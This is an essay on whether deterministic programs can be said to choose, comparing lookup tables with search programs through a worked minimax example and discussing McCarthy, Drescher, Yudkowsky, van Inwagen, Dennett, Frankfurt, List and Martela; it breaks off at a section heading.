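| Sticks in the pile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks to take | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

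A new program that reads only the second row will make the same move as the original for every pile. If someone changes the last entry from 2 to 3, the new program will take three sticks from a pile of ten. It has no record of what taking one or two would lead to, so the change does not affect any comparison between moves.

We can build a table of stored responses for any deterministic program that always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs. If the program remembers earlier inputs, the table needs an entry for each possible history of inputs, as in Block's machine. So for every option-comparing program of this kind, there is a stored-response program with the same input-output function, and the two agree even on inputs that nobody will ever enter. If choosing means comparing options, we cannot tell whether a program chooses from its input-output function, even if we know the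 whole function.

One could avoid this conclusion by saying that choosing is just having the right function. The table of stick moves and the three-line program would then both choose, but only in the sense of selecting, which the sceptic never denied that programs can do.

Programs can make the same moves through very different processes. The chess program Stockfish can search over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, while a program with a table of best moves reads a single entry. But not every difference between processes matters to choosing. *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, by Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, compares several ways of storing the same endgame results. One is a decision diagram, which reaches the result by checking the position one bit at a time. The standard Syzygy format took up about half as much disk space as the diagram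 but was about ten times slower to read. These processes differ but give the same results, and a decision diagram doesn't compare moves any more than a plain list does.

Syzygy combines lookup with a small search. To save space, it sometimes stores something other than the true result when a capture is possible, then searches through the captures to find the result when a program queries it. So part of what looks like lookup from outside is a comparison of moves. The answers are the same in every tablebase format, so we could not have learned this from them.

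### Who or what evaluated the options

A defender of the table can reply that a good table wins because something worked out beforehand which moves are good, since a table of random moves would lose. On this view, the table still contains that evaluation, and the program uses it when it plays from the table.

This is true, but it leaves open who or what did the evaluating. The programmers did it for Block's machine, and whoever decided that 20 degrees was comfortable did it for the thermostat. It is harder to find a person who did it for the endgame tables. Bojun Guo spent five months generating the seven-piece table with a program by Ronald de Man (who posts as syzygy), but neither of them worked out the moves. For each position, the program checked where the available moves led and whether any of them won. If anything compared those moves, it was de Man's program in 2018, and the positions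 it covered include trillions that will never come up in a game.

As wasps evolved, they behaved in various ways, and some of those ways died out. Wasps with a good nesting routine presumably left more offspring, so the routine reflects what worked in the past. But natural selection doesn't represent untried routines or predict how they would turn out. A useful response can therefore exist even if nothing ever considered the alternatives. Training may produce a similar result in neural networks that play chess without explicit search.

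Even if a table records an earlier choice, it does not follow that the table makes that choice again. Suppose a woman decides at home one morning that she will take the ferry if the bridge is closed. She finds it closed and drives to the ferry without thinking about it again. It is natural to say that she chose the ferry, because she did so that morning. If she had given the same instruction to a hired driver who simply followed it, the choice would still have been hers, not the driver's. A table of best moves is like the driver in that it carries out a choice made by someone else, although the driver could have refused.

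A program can still choose when it uses stored evaluations, though. Search programs save the scores of positions they have examined and reuse them if the same position comes up through a different order of moves. It would be strange to say that such a program stops comparing its options whenever it reuses a score. The same is true of a program that plays from an ordinary endgame table, which stores results. It looks up the result of each legal move and takes the best, so it compares its options now, even though another program evaluated them years ago. If someone changed the stored result of the move it was about to play from "won" to "lost", it would play a different winning move if there was one, so it passes the test for having options represented inside it. If a programmer replaced the results with a list of best moves, the program would play exactly as before but would no longer compare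 anything.

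## Programs that compare options before acting

An option-comparing program works out what to do while it runs. It goes through four steps:

1. List the actions available in the present situation.
2. Predict the situation that each action would lead to.
3. Score each predicted situation.
4. Output the action with the highest score.

In symbols:

a* = argmax V(result(s, a))

Here s is the present situation, result(s, a) is the situation the program predicts if it takes action a, and V is the evaluation function, which scores a situation. "Argmax" gives the action that leads to the highest score, not the score itself. None of this requires chance. If two actions tie, the program can take the one listed first.

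### A small game tree

What a chess move leads to depends on the opponent, so a chess program also has to predict replies. Suppose it has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. (Real positions often have thirty or more moves, but the procedure is the same.) The program gives each of the nine resulting positions this score:

score = pawns ahead + w × extra moves

"Pawns ahead" is the program's lead in material, and "extra moves" is how many more legal moves it has than the opponent. Either number is negative if the opponent has more. The weight w, which the programmer has set to 0.1, determines how much extra moves count.

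| Move and reply | Pawns ahead | Extra moves | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 1 | −6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| A3 | 2 | −4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| B1 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B2 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| C1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C2 | −2 | 8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| C3 | 3 | 1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The program assumes that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, so it values each move at the lowest score among its three replies. That score is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C, so the program plays A. C3 has the highest score in the column, but playing C would lead to it only if the opponent blundered.

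If the programmer raises w to 0.2 and leaves the board, the rules and the search unchanged, A is worth −0.2, B 0.6 and C −0.4, so the program plays B. With w at 0.5, it would play C. These scores determine the program's move, whether or not they mean anything to it.

The program doesn't have to score all nine positions. With w at 0.1, it has already calculated that A is worth 0.4 when it scores B2 at 0.3. B can't be worth more than 0.3, so the program can skip B3. It can skip C3 for the same reason after scoring C2. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes the value of the best move.

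### McCarthy's deterministic chooser

According to McCarthy (2000), a car has no free will, a chess program has "a little free will" because it considers alternatives, and a human being has a lot. An ordinary car turns left when the driver turns the wheel left, and nothing in it represents the option of turning right.

Two years later, in the paper on simple deterministic free will, McCarthy wrote this down as a formula for an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, in a situation s:

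```
Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
    then a1 else a2
```

Under another formula, the actor does whatever Choose gives. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who prefers any situation in which he is richer. One action would leave John with two million dollars and the other with one million, so the formulas imply that he takes the first.

In the formulas, Result describes what each action would lead to but not which one John takes, so on its own it leaves both futures possible. Choose then selects one. A deterministic process can therefore contain a nondeterministic description of the world and use it to work out what to do. McCarthy thinks the feeling of free will comes from this, because people can observe themselves after they have identified their options but before they have picked one.

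The results in the formula include only part of the state of the world. John's contain only an amount of money, and a chess program's contain only a position. McCarthy thought that deciding what a result should contain was part of the problem of building human-level AI.

McCarthy disagreed with philosophers who tie free will to complexity, and suggested that greedy John might be about the simplest possible case of it. Many readers will doubt that two lines of logic are enough for free will. McCarthy offered them the phrase "imitation free will", and the choice of name matters little. The formula describes well what it is to compare options and act on the comparison, but it doesn't show that this is all people want when they want to be free.

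### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy's 2000 paper opens with a remark by Sarah McCarthy, aged four: "I can, but I won't." To explain how this could be true of a deterministic machine, he imagines cutting the wires that carry the machine's output and feeding in other signals by hand. The machine can bring something about if some sequence of signals on those wires would do so.

His example has three small machines joined by wires, all starting in state 0. At the first step, machine 1 sends a 2 to machine 2, which adds the 2 to its own state. Machine 2's state never goes down, so it will never be 1. But if machine 1 had sent a 1 instead, machine 2 would have gone to state 1. So machine 1 can put machine 2 in state 1, but won't. Machine 3 can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from machine 1 takes machine 2 past 1.

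What a person can do, on this definition, depends on where we cut. If we cut at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle. If we cut at an imagined "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, he can't dial the President's secret number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy thought that each of these senses of "can" was useful and that we shouldn't look for a single best one.

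In this sense of "can", even a thermostat can switch the heating on at 25 degrees, because the right signal on its output wire would do it. What a machine can do then depends on its place in the world and not on what goes on inside it, so this definition can't be used to identify which machines choose. To identify those, McCarthy relies on whether the machine considers its alternatives.

He also asks how much the machine knows about its options, and he finds chess programs lacking in this respect. A program usually examines its moves one at a time and compares only their scores, whereas a person compares the consequences in detail. In the worked example, the program compares only the scores 0.4 and 0.3. A person might notice that A wins a pawn but leaves the pieces with little room, while B keeps them active.

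People also think about their options as a set. Chess players call a position "cramped" if it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. The "extra moves" in the worked example give the program a little of this knowledge, but only as a count. McCarthy wanted robots that could notice when they had too few possibilities and arrange to have more next time, like someone who drives to work instead of cycling so they can shop on the way home. He guessed that a program as strong as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, would very likely need a richer structure of this kind if it used only a millionth of the computation.

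These are limits on what the program can do with its options, but they don't show that it has no options. A person who compares two job offers only by salary is still choosing between them.

### Drescher's fruit and cliff

Drescher contrasts situation-action machines, the stored-response programs of the previous section, with what he calls choice machines. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he gives the example of an agent in a simulated world that will get some fruit if it moves to its right and fall off a cliff if it moves to its left. The agent predicts both outcomes, gives the fruit a positive value and the fall a negative one, and moves right.

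The program that runs this world determines everything that happens in it, including the agent's move. Drescher argues that the agent still makes a choice, because choosing is a kind of computation, and a computation takes place even when its outcome is already determined. A computer, for example, really adds a list of numbers even though the total was bound to come out as it did. According to Clark's (2006) review of *Good and Real*, Drescher makes the same point in that book about a motor, which really exerts force even if it was always going to. The comparison works if choosing is a process like adding or spinning, but an opponent who thinks that choosing needs an open future will deny that it is.

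The agent stays away from the cliff because it has predicted that it would fall if it went there. The prediction affects what the agent does even though the fall never happens. If a programmer replaced that prediction with one of a larger helping of fruit, the agent would walk off the edge.

A situation-action machine with the rule "if there is a cliff on the left, go right" would make the same move. Suppose someone then builds a bridge over the drop, with more fruit on the far side. Once the choice machine has a new prediction for moving left, it can compare the options as before. The situation-action machine needs a new rule, which somebody has to work out.

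In *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts*, Anna Salamon (2009) asks why anyone would design a "could/should agent", one that uses ideas like "could" and "should", rather than a look-up table or a jumble of wires. Drescher correctly observes that a choice machine will achieve its goals better than an agent that acts at random or one that does nothing because the future is fixed, but a good table would do just as well. One commenter gave a better answer, that an agent is a highly compressed form of an equivalent table. In the worked example, a programmer changed the program's move by changing one number. The same change would alter its play in a vast number of other positions, while anyone with a table would have to correct each of those entries.

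One commenter concluded that there is no clear line between agents and other jumbles of wires. Another argued that an agent differs from a planet because it internally evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. This criterion is close to the test of whether a system represents options internally.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky explains the word "could" using an early planning method called forward chaining. The planner starts with a list containing only its current state. It adds every state that one of its actions would lead to, then every state that an action would lead to from those, and so on. If the goal appears on the list, the planner outputs the actions that lead to it.

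Yudkowsky calls the states on the list "reachable". If you know one road from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, you can work out that Berkeley is reachable from San Jose without setting off. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain runs some planning method like this, and that the thought "I could go to Berkeley" is what it feels like to have labeled Berkeley reachable.

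A planner has to treat all its actions as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky concludes that a decision algorithm can't simply output the only action it will ever output, because it must first work out the consequences of several. This is true of a program that has to find the answer itself, but not of a table of best moves, which just outputs the move stored for each position.

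In the discussion under the essay, Joseph Knecht objected that the explanation goes in a circle. Yudkowsky had challenged his readers to explain "could" without words like "can", "able" and "possible", and "reachable" just means "able to be reached". Yudkowsky replied that the word didn't matter and that Knecht could replace it with "fizzbin". The rules would then be:

1. Label every action fizzbin.
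2. Label the reliable consequence of anything fizzbin as fizzbin too.
3. If the goal gets the label, output the actions that led to it.

A machine made of transistors can follow these rules, and nothing in them mentions possibility.

Knecht objected that the rules still divide states into those that it is possible to label fizzbin and those that it isn't, so that possibility needs its own explanation. He said these explanations either go on forever or end in a basic notion of possibility that the search doesn't explain. Nick Tarleton answered that because the algorithm is deterministic, there are only states that get the label and states that don't. Another commenter pointed out that people often label something reachable when it is physically impossible, and that many accidents happen this way.

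Yudkowsky and Tarleton seem right about the label. When a program marks a square on a chessboard, we can describe everything it does without saying that anything is possible. But the second rule needs a "reliable consequence" for actions that the program will never take. Yudkowsky said in a later comment that the program finds one by setting part of its model to a value by fiat and working out what the other parts would then be. So Knecht could still ask what makes the answer correct if the program never takes the action.

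Scott Aaronson raised a different problem in the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*. A clever algorithm examines few possibilities, so if what an agent could do depends on what its algorithm examines, a slow and wasteful algorithm has more choices than a fast one. People often rule out options without examining each one. Yudkowsky gives the example of trying to cover a board with dominoes. If we colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, every domino must cover one of each, so no arrangement can cover a board with unequal numbers of the two colours.

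Aaronson suggested talking about the whole space of states, including those the algorithm never visits. This seems sensible, as long as we distinguish the states in the space from the ones the program compares. Every legal move is open to a chess program in McCarthy's sense of "can". If the program discards a move without predicting where it leads, the move is still open, but the program has not weighed it. People make a similar distinction when they say, in an example of McCarthy's, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't".

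### Considering an action that will not happen

A program can consider an action that it is certain not to take. For example, a chess program that will play move A can still consider move C. It copies the position in its memory, makes move C on the copy, scores what follows and discards the copy. The rules of chess determine what C leads to, whether or not anybody plays it. Until the program has finished comparing moves, nothing in its memory records that it will play A.

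A commenter on Salamon's outline used the 2008 American election to make the general point. A computer can store "the president is Obama" or "the president is McCain" in exactly the same format. Which one is true depends on what happened in the world, not on how the computer represents it. We can represent situations that never occur because we represent them with the same parts we use for situations that do.

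Comparing options is harder when a program's model of the world includes the program itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask what would happen if a deterministic algorithm gave a different output from the one it gives. This is like asking what would happen if 7 + 5 were 13, and it isn't obvious that the question has an answer.

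In one game, two copies of the same program each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a copy predicts the results of its move by holding the other copy's move fixed, it defects, because defecting is worth 2p + 1 on average and cooperating is worth 2p, where p is the probability that the other copy cooperates. If it instead takes into account that both copies must make the same move, it cooperates, because cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

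In both cases, the program has the same options and payoffs and maximizes its score. Only its way of working out result(s, a) has changed. Soares and Fallenstein think cooperating is better, but many decision theorists defend defecting. So the formula at the start of this section is incomplete until somebody decides what "would" means in it, and experts disagree about that.

One might hope to get the answer from logic alone. Soares and Fallenstein consider a procedure that starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some action leads to it. Suppose that we use it to advise a program with three possible outputs, High, Med and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program's code makes it output Low every time. If the procedure checks Med before High, it goes wrong as follows:

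1. It can prove from the code that the program does not output Med.
2. In standard logic, a false statement implies anything.
3. It can therefore prove "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3".
4. It recommends Med, which is really worth only 2.

The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own output. If it could prove that it would not output Med, it could also prove that Med leads to the best outcome. It would then output either Med, which would contradict the first proof, or another action that it had proved to lead to the best outcome. So as long as its axioms are consistent, it either gets the best outcome or cannot prove that it won't take any given action. But no real computer could run the procedure, because the procedure has to know in every case whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein leave open whether any satisfactory general method exists.

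*The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* argues that we don't need a special kind of "if". It defends the ordinary "if" of logic, on which "if I do this, that will follow" is false only when I do this and that doesn't follow. The example with Med shows how this can fail once someone has proved that an action won't happen. Before then, the ordinary "if" is more useful, because an agent that hasn't ruled out any action can't make the statement true just by denying that it will act.

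Drescher admits that the talk has no formal theory of what would be the case if an agent acted differently, and that a fully convincing argument would need one. This is a gap in the theory of how an agent should predict, but existing programs still compare options. A chess program's model contains the board but not the program itself, so the difficulty doesn't arise for it. People have no agreed theory of this either, yet they can compare options such as two restaurants.

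### Guided missiles and other cases in between

Many machines are more sophisticated than a thermostat but don't list and score their possible actions. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes two things that people call optimization. In selection, a process can try many candidates, measure how good each one is, and output the best. In control, a process gets only one path through the world, and every step affects the outcome. A process can be very good at control without doing any selection.

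Demski arranges examples by how much they resemble an agent. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but has no sensors and takes no actions. A thermostat senses an error and corrects it. A plant does this in far more complicated ways, although no part of it obviously represents a goal. A guided missile may have a simple model of the world that tracks its target, but Demski thinks it probably calculates its course with a formula rather than by searching. A chess program has to play one real game, so it is a controller, but it uses selection to find each move.

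A simplified missile shows what the difference comes to. Suppose that it flies at 400 metres per second and its target is crossing its line of sight at right angles at 200 metres per second. To hit the target, the missile must aim ahead of it by an angle θ, where

sin θ = 200/400

so θ is 30 degrees. The missile predicts where the target will be and has something like a goal, but it calculates a single heading and never represents another. A different missile might simulate every heading from 0 to 90 degrees, one degree at a time, and take the one that passes closest to the target. It would also fly at 30 degrees, but it would have compared 91 options.

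Demski thinks that things become "agent-like" at some point before they start to search, and the missile with the formula makes this plausible. It responds to changes in the target's course and can be wrong about where the target is. But it has no alternatives to consider, so it doesn't deliberate, and if we say that it chose its heading, we mean only that it selected one.

Some programs compare each move with a standard instead of with the other moves. McCarthy mentions chess programs that take the first move they find good enough. If the program in the worked example accepted anything worth at least 0.4, it would play A without looking at B or C. If A were worth only 0.2, it would go on to reject B and then C. People often look for a parking space in the same way, and it would be strict to say that they don't choose one, though a driver who takes the first space hasn't compared it with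 the second.

Other programs compare actions without predicting their results. A simple chess program might give every capture three points and every check two, and play the move with the most points. It represents several moves and compares their scores, so it passes the test for having options represented inside it, although it doesn't represent where any of them leads. McCarthy considered extending his formula to preferences between actions themselves, but doubted that it was worthwhile, because he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. A promise may be an exception, since people sometimes keep one because they gave it and not because of what will follow. Still, a program that only gives points for captures and checks can take a pawn and lose its queen as a result, and people would probably say that a player who did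 that hadn't considered their options.

Even a program that searches thoroughly has to determine which position to examine next. Demski notes that it could do this with another search, which is sometimes worthwhile when each evaluation takes a lot of computation. Usually, though, programs follow a fixed rule, such as examining captures first. If every comparison needed an earlier comparison to determine what to compare, neither programs nor people could begin comparing.

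## Whether a choice needs the ability to do otherwise

A deterministic chess program that compares three moves and picks one will pick the same move every time someone restarts it from the same state. Many people conclude that it never had a choice, because choosing requires having been able to do something else. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for this view, the consequence argument, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He was writing about people, but the argument also applies to programs.

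### The consequence argument

Uzquiano, in *The Consequence Argument*, describes the argument's core idea as a "transfer of powerlessness". I have no control over the laws of nature or over the world before I was born. If determinism is true, together they entail everything I do, so I have no control over that either.

In the formal version, Np means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, a choice about whether p. □p means that p is necessary, so that it would be true however the world had gone. Information Philosopher's *For Scholars* gives van Inwagen's two rules:

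- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some time in the distant past, L the laws of nature, and P any truth at all, such as "Ann had soup for lunch". The argument then goes:

1. □((P₀ & L) → P), because determinism is true.
2. □(P₀ → (L → P)), from 1.
3. N(P₀ → (L → P)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀, because no one has a choice about the distant past.
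5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

To apply this to the chess program, let P₀ be its starting state and the position on the board, L its code together with the fact that the hardware works, and P "the program plays A". The programmer had a choice about the code, so N must now mean that the program itself has no choice. The premises then look even safer than they do for people, because the program had no part in writing its code or setting up the board.

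Running the program a thousand times and getting A each time confirms step 1, which nobody disputes. It doesn't support Beta, which *How to Make Beta Better* describes as the focus of much of the debate. Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to the two rules. Suppose a woman has a coin and doesn't toss it. She has no choice about whether it fails to land heads, because she can't make a coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. The rules imply that she has no choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails. But she does, because she could have tossed it.

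The usual repair is to make N stricter, so that Np means nobody could have done anything after which p *might* have been false. The woman could have tossed the coin, and it might have landed heads, so the first step of the counterexample no longer holds. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* points out that this repair makes the premises harder to defend, and shows that strengthening only one of them is enough. Neither version helps show that the chess program has a choice, because nothing it does could have given it a different starting state. A better way to resist the conclusion is to ask what "having a choice" and "could" mean.

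### "It would have, if it had scored differently"

In the previous section's example, the program scored move A at 0.4 and move B at 0.3. Many compatibilists would say that "it could have played B" just means that it would have played B if B had scored higher than A. In that sense the program could have played B, partly because it is deterministic. If its moves depended on chance, it might not have played the higher-scoring one.

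On this reading, the consequence argument has true premises and a false conclusion. If someone raised B's score to 0.5 in the program's memory, the code and the starting position would stay the same, so the program has no choice about those. But the program would play B, so it does have a choice about the move.

As it stands, the reading is too broad. Suppose a programmer adds a line that scores castling at −1,000 in every position. It is still true that the program would castle if castling had scored 5, but castling can never score 5, so it would be odd to say that the program could have castled. We can fix this by requiring that some legal position would give the move the score in question. B passes this test, because it would have been worth 0.6 if the opponent's best reply had left the program with six extra moves instead of three.

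An incompatibilist will answer that this is a fact about another position, and that the question was whether the program could have played B in this one.

### Dennett's two chess programs

Daniel Dennett thought this was the wrong question. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he imagines two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on a deterministic computer. They use random numbers generated from a seed, so the games differ, but restarting the whole series produces the same games.

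Suppose a chess program loses a game that it would have saved by castling, and we ask whether it could have castled. It never will if we replay exactly that game, but we learn very little from that. Dennett suggests looking at slightly different games instead. If the program often castles in similar positions, then it could have castled here and just happened not to. If it has no routine for castling, or never searches far enough ahead to find the benefit, then it could not have. Engineers and chess players would want to know which is true.

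Dennett also argues that determinism does not make everything inevitable. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid, and patterns called eaters destroy gliders and then repair themselves. Designers can build patterns that avoid destruction by moving away or blocking an attacker. So some things in a deterministic world can avoid harm. "Inevitable" just means "unavoidable", so the harm they avoid is not inevitable.

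Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, finds two readings of this argument and thinks neither helps Dennett. The argument might mean only that the harms that never happened were not inevitable. Incompatibilists already agree, because they say only that whatever does happen is inevitable. The argument might instead mean that the actual events could have gone otherwise. Dennett can say this if "could" covers worlds slightly different from the actual one, but then "inevitable" also has two senses. Given exactly the same conditions, every step in the Game of Life was bound to happen, and the word's origin doesn't prevent anyone from using "inevitable" to mean that.

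Her criticism applies equally to Dennett's chess programs. He has shown that the losing program could have castled in games much like this one, but the incompatibilist is worried about whether it could have castled in this exact game.

The philosopher J. L. Austin missed a short putt and said that he could have holed it. Steward takes "could" to mean that he had an ability, in the actual world, at the moment when he missed. Dennett would instead check whether Austin holes the putt in similar worlds. For Steward, that tells us at most what Austin would or might have done. If we tried to find out what he could have done in those worlds, we would need still more worlds to settle that, and so on without end.

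This seems right about the everyday word, and it seems natural to extend it to machines. A program that can castle still has that ability in a game where it doesn't castle, just as Austin was still a good golfer when he missed. But Steward herself would not accept this for a deterministic world. She thinks if only one future is physically possible, nothing else could have happened, and she takes our everyday talk of abilities as a reason to doubt that our world is deterministic.

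### Outcomes fixed through the choice

Some people go further and conclude that if the outcome is already fixed, choosing makes no difference to it. In *Timeless Control* (2008), Yudkowsky blames this on a mistaken picture of causes. People imagine a "Determinator" that writes down at dawn what you will choose at 7:00, and separately writes down whether the lamp will be on at 7:02:

```
Around the choice:    Determinator ──> choice at 7:00
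                      Determinator ──> lamp at 7:02

Through the choice:   state at 6:00 ──> choice at 7:00 ──> lamp at 7:02
```

Changing the choice would leave the lamp as it was in the upper picture but would change it in the lower one, even though the state at 6:00 fixes both the choice and the lamp. Yudkowsky thinks physics fits the lower picture, because causes work through whatever is next to them in space and time. A deterministic chess program certainly fits it. The code fixes the move only through the scores, so altering them halfway through would change the move.

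Yudkowsky also answers the complaint that nobody can change a future that is already fixed. A lamp can be off at 7:00 and on at 7:02, but its state at 7:02 can't change, because at that moment the lamp is either on or off. This would be true even if determinism were false. If someone freely saves three children from a fire at 6:30, nobody can undo that by 7:30, yet we don't conclude that the rescuer had no choice. Yudkowsky asks why a fixed future should take away the rescuer's freedom if a fixed past doesn't.

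An incompatibilist can answer that the rescue is fixed now because the rescuer chose it, whereas in a deterministic world it was already fixed by things that happened before the rescuer was born. *Timeless Control* is a good reply to the student who thinks the exam result is already settled and so decides not to revise, but a weaker one to van Inwagen, whose argument does not include the claim that the past bypasses our choices. Where a falling rock lands also depends on each bump it hits, so being part of the chain of causes can't be enough to make something a choice. The chess program differs from the rock because its part of the chain is a comparison of moves.

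Drescher's comparison with adding up a list of numbers supports the same conclusion, because the program really compares its moves. But van Inwagen could accept that too and still say the program has no choice about how the comparison comes out.

Drescher gives a bolder reply that attacks step 4. In the transcript of his talk, he defines a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if the laws of physics would lead from its state then to his right hand being raised now. If he raises his hand, the universe had the property, and if he lowers it, the universe did not. He can't change the past or cause it to be different, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about that past property as about his hand.

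Few people believe they have a choice about the distant past, and an incompatibilist would take the example as further proof that Drescher has no choice about his hand. But Drescher uses "choice" for whatever depends on the outcome of his deliberation. In a deterministic world, the property of the distant past does depend on that outcome, in the sense that neither can occur without the other. Van Inwagen uses "choice" for a power that the past and the laws leave open. If choosing is comparing options and acting on the result, a deterministic program can choose in Drescher's sense and lacks only van Inwagen's power.

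### An override that never acts

In a 1969 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done anything else. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will force the decision if Jones is about to decide differently. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

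We can build the same arrangement around the chess program by adding a supervisor:

1. The program scores A, B and C and names the move with the highest score.
2. If that move is A, the supervisor passes it on.
3. If it is any other move, the supervisor replaces it with A.

With the scores at 0.4, 0.3 and −1.2, the program returns A and the supervisor passes it on. With the supervisor in place, the output would be A whatever the scores were, so the machine would not have played B even if B had scored higher. But the program made the same comparison as before. If it chose A without the supervisor, it is hard to see why adding code that did not intervene would mean it no longer chose A.

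This affects how we test for options inside a system. If we raise B's score in the combined machine, the machine's output stays the same, and we might wrongly conclude that nothing in it compares moves. We should instead test the part that scores moves, because raising B's score changes that part's output.

Critics of Frankfurt reply that Jones still had one alternative, because he could have begun to decide differently and made Black step in. The program has the same alternative in the sense that it would have named B if B had scored higher, but not in the incompatibilist's sense, because its state and code already fix what it names. So the example won't convince someone who thinks that a deterministic program never chooses. It is more useful against people who agree that the program chooses but say this is because its output could have been different.

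### Possibilities at the level of the agent

Unlike Frankfurt, List thinks free will requires alternatives. Dennett used Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other", as an example of someone who acted freely without being able to do otherwise. List replies that Luther could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

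List's own account depends on how much detail a description contains. Suppose that a diner has read a menu and hasn't yet ordered. The diner's brain and surroundings could be in either of two full physical states, s1 and s2, which differ in some tiny way:

```
Full physical state:   s1 ──> s3        s2 ──> s4

Agent's state:         {s1, s2}  "has read the menu, wants lunch"
                          ├──> {s3}  "orders soup"
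                          └──> {s4}  "orders fish"
```

Each full state has exactly one successor, so the physics is deterministic. But a description of the diner as an agent doesn't distinguish s1 from s2, so either order is possible from "has read the menu, wants lunch". List calls this agential possibility. In his view, it is the kind that matters for free will, because the best explanations of what people do are about agents with options.

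The diagram alone proves very little, because "rolling towards the fork" also covers many full states of a rock, some of which lead into the left gully and some into the right. List himself says that any kind of system can be deterministic in one description and indeterministic in a coarser one. He excludes rocks by requiring that the thing be best explained as an agent.

Whether an agent has alternatives also depends on how much we include in its state. If we add that the diner likes soup best and always orders their favourite, only soup remains possible. List would not want to say that the diner then has no choice. List himself always orders a non-alcoholic drink, and his friends can predict it, but he thinks he could still order something else. So the alternatives must be whatever the situation offers, regardless of which one the agent prefers. In that sense, the chess program has alternatives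 too, and List's reason for excluding it must be that we don't need to see it as an agent.

An incompatibilist will say that s1 and s2 are different situations and that the diner was only ever in one of them. List can reply that nobody mentions s1 when explaining a lunch order. I find it hard to see how either side could persuade the other, because they disagree about which description determines what somebody can do.

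### List's conditions and Martela's two agents

Having alternatives is one of List's three conditions for free will. The others are intentional agency, which means pursuing goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, and causal control. A person's intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of their arm if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without the intention, they would not raise it.
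2. With the same intention in similar circumstances, they would still raise it.

A precise brain state usually fails the first test, because the person would still have raised their arm if a few neurons had fired differently. For an AI system, we would ask whether its actions vary with its goals and its representations of the world, or only with details of the underlying algorithm. List thinks all of this can come in degrees, and he does not claim that any current system meets the conditions.

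Frank Martela's 2025 study examines Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. According to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, such agents set their own goals, break them into plans, and adjust the plans as they get feedback. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain what Voyager and Spitenik do is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives, and act on their intentions. In his view, as reported in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, having alternatives doesn't require an agent to escape causality, but it does require internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that give the agent several options.

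Martela calls this functional free will and distinguishes it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter the physical chain of causes. List would drop the distinction because he holds that free will is not a physical property, and the distinction makes the functional kind sound inferior.

Spitenik is fictional, so it can illustrate the conditions but can't provide evidence that anything meets them. Voyager is a better test. In Aalto University's announcement, Martela says that we have to assume free will to understand such agents and predict what they do. The claim is weaker for prediction, because someone with a copy of Voyager, the same game state and the same random numbers could find out its next action by running the copy, without considering its goals. But that wouldn't explain why Voyager did one thing instead of another. To explain that, it seems natural to say that it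 was looking for iron and had no pickaxe.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's framework has a structural ambiguity in its idea of autonomy, drawing partly on Robert Kane's question of where an agent's choices originate. A critic may think it matters more that people gave these AI agents their first instructions than how many options the agents have. This objection concerns whether their choices are free rather than whether they choose at all, since a system could compare its options whoever set its goal.

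### Deliberating about a settled outcome

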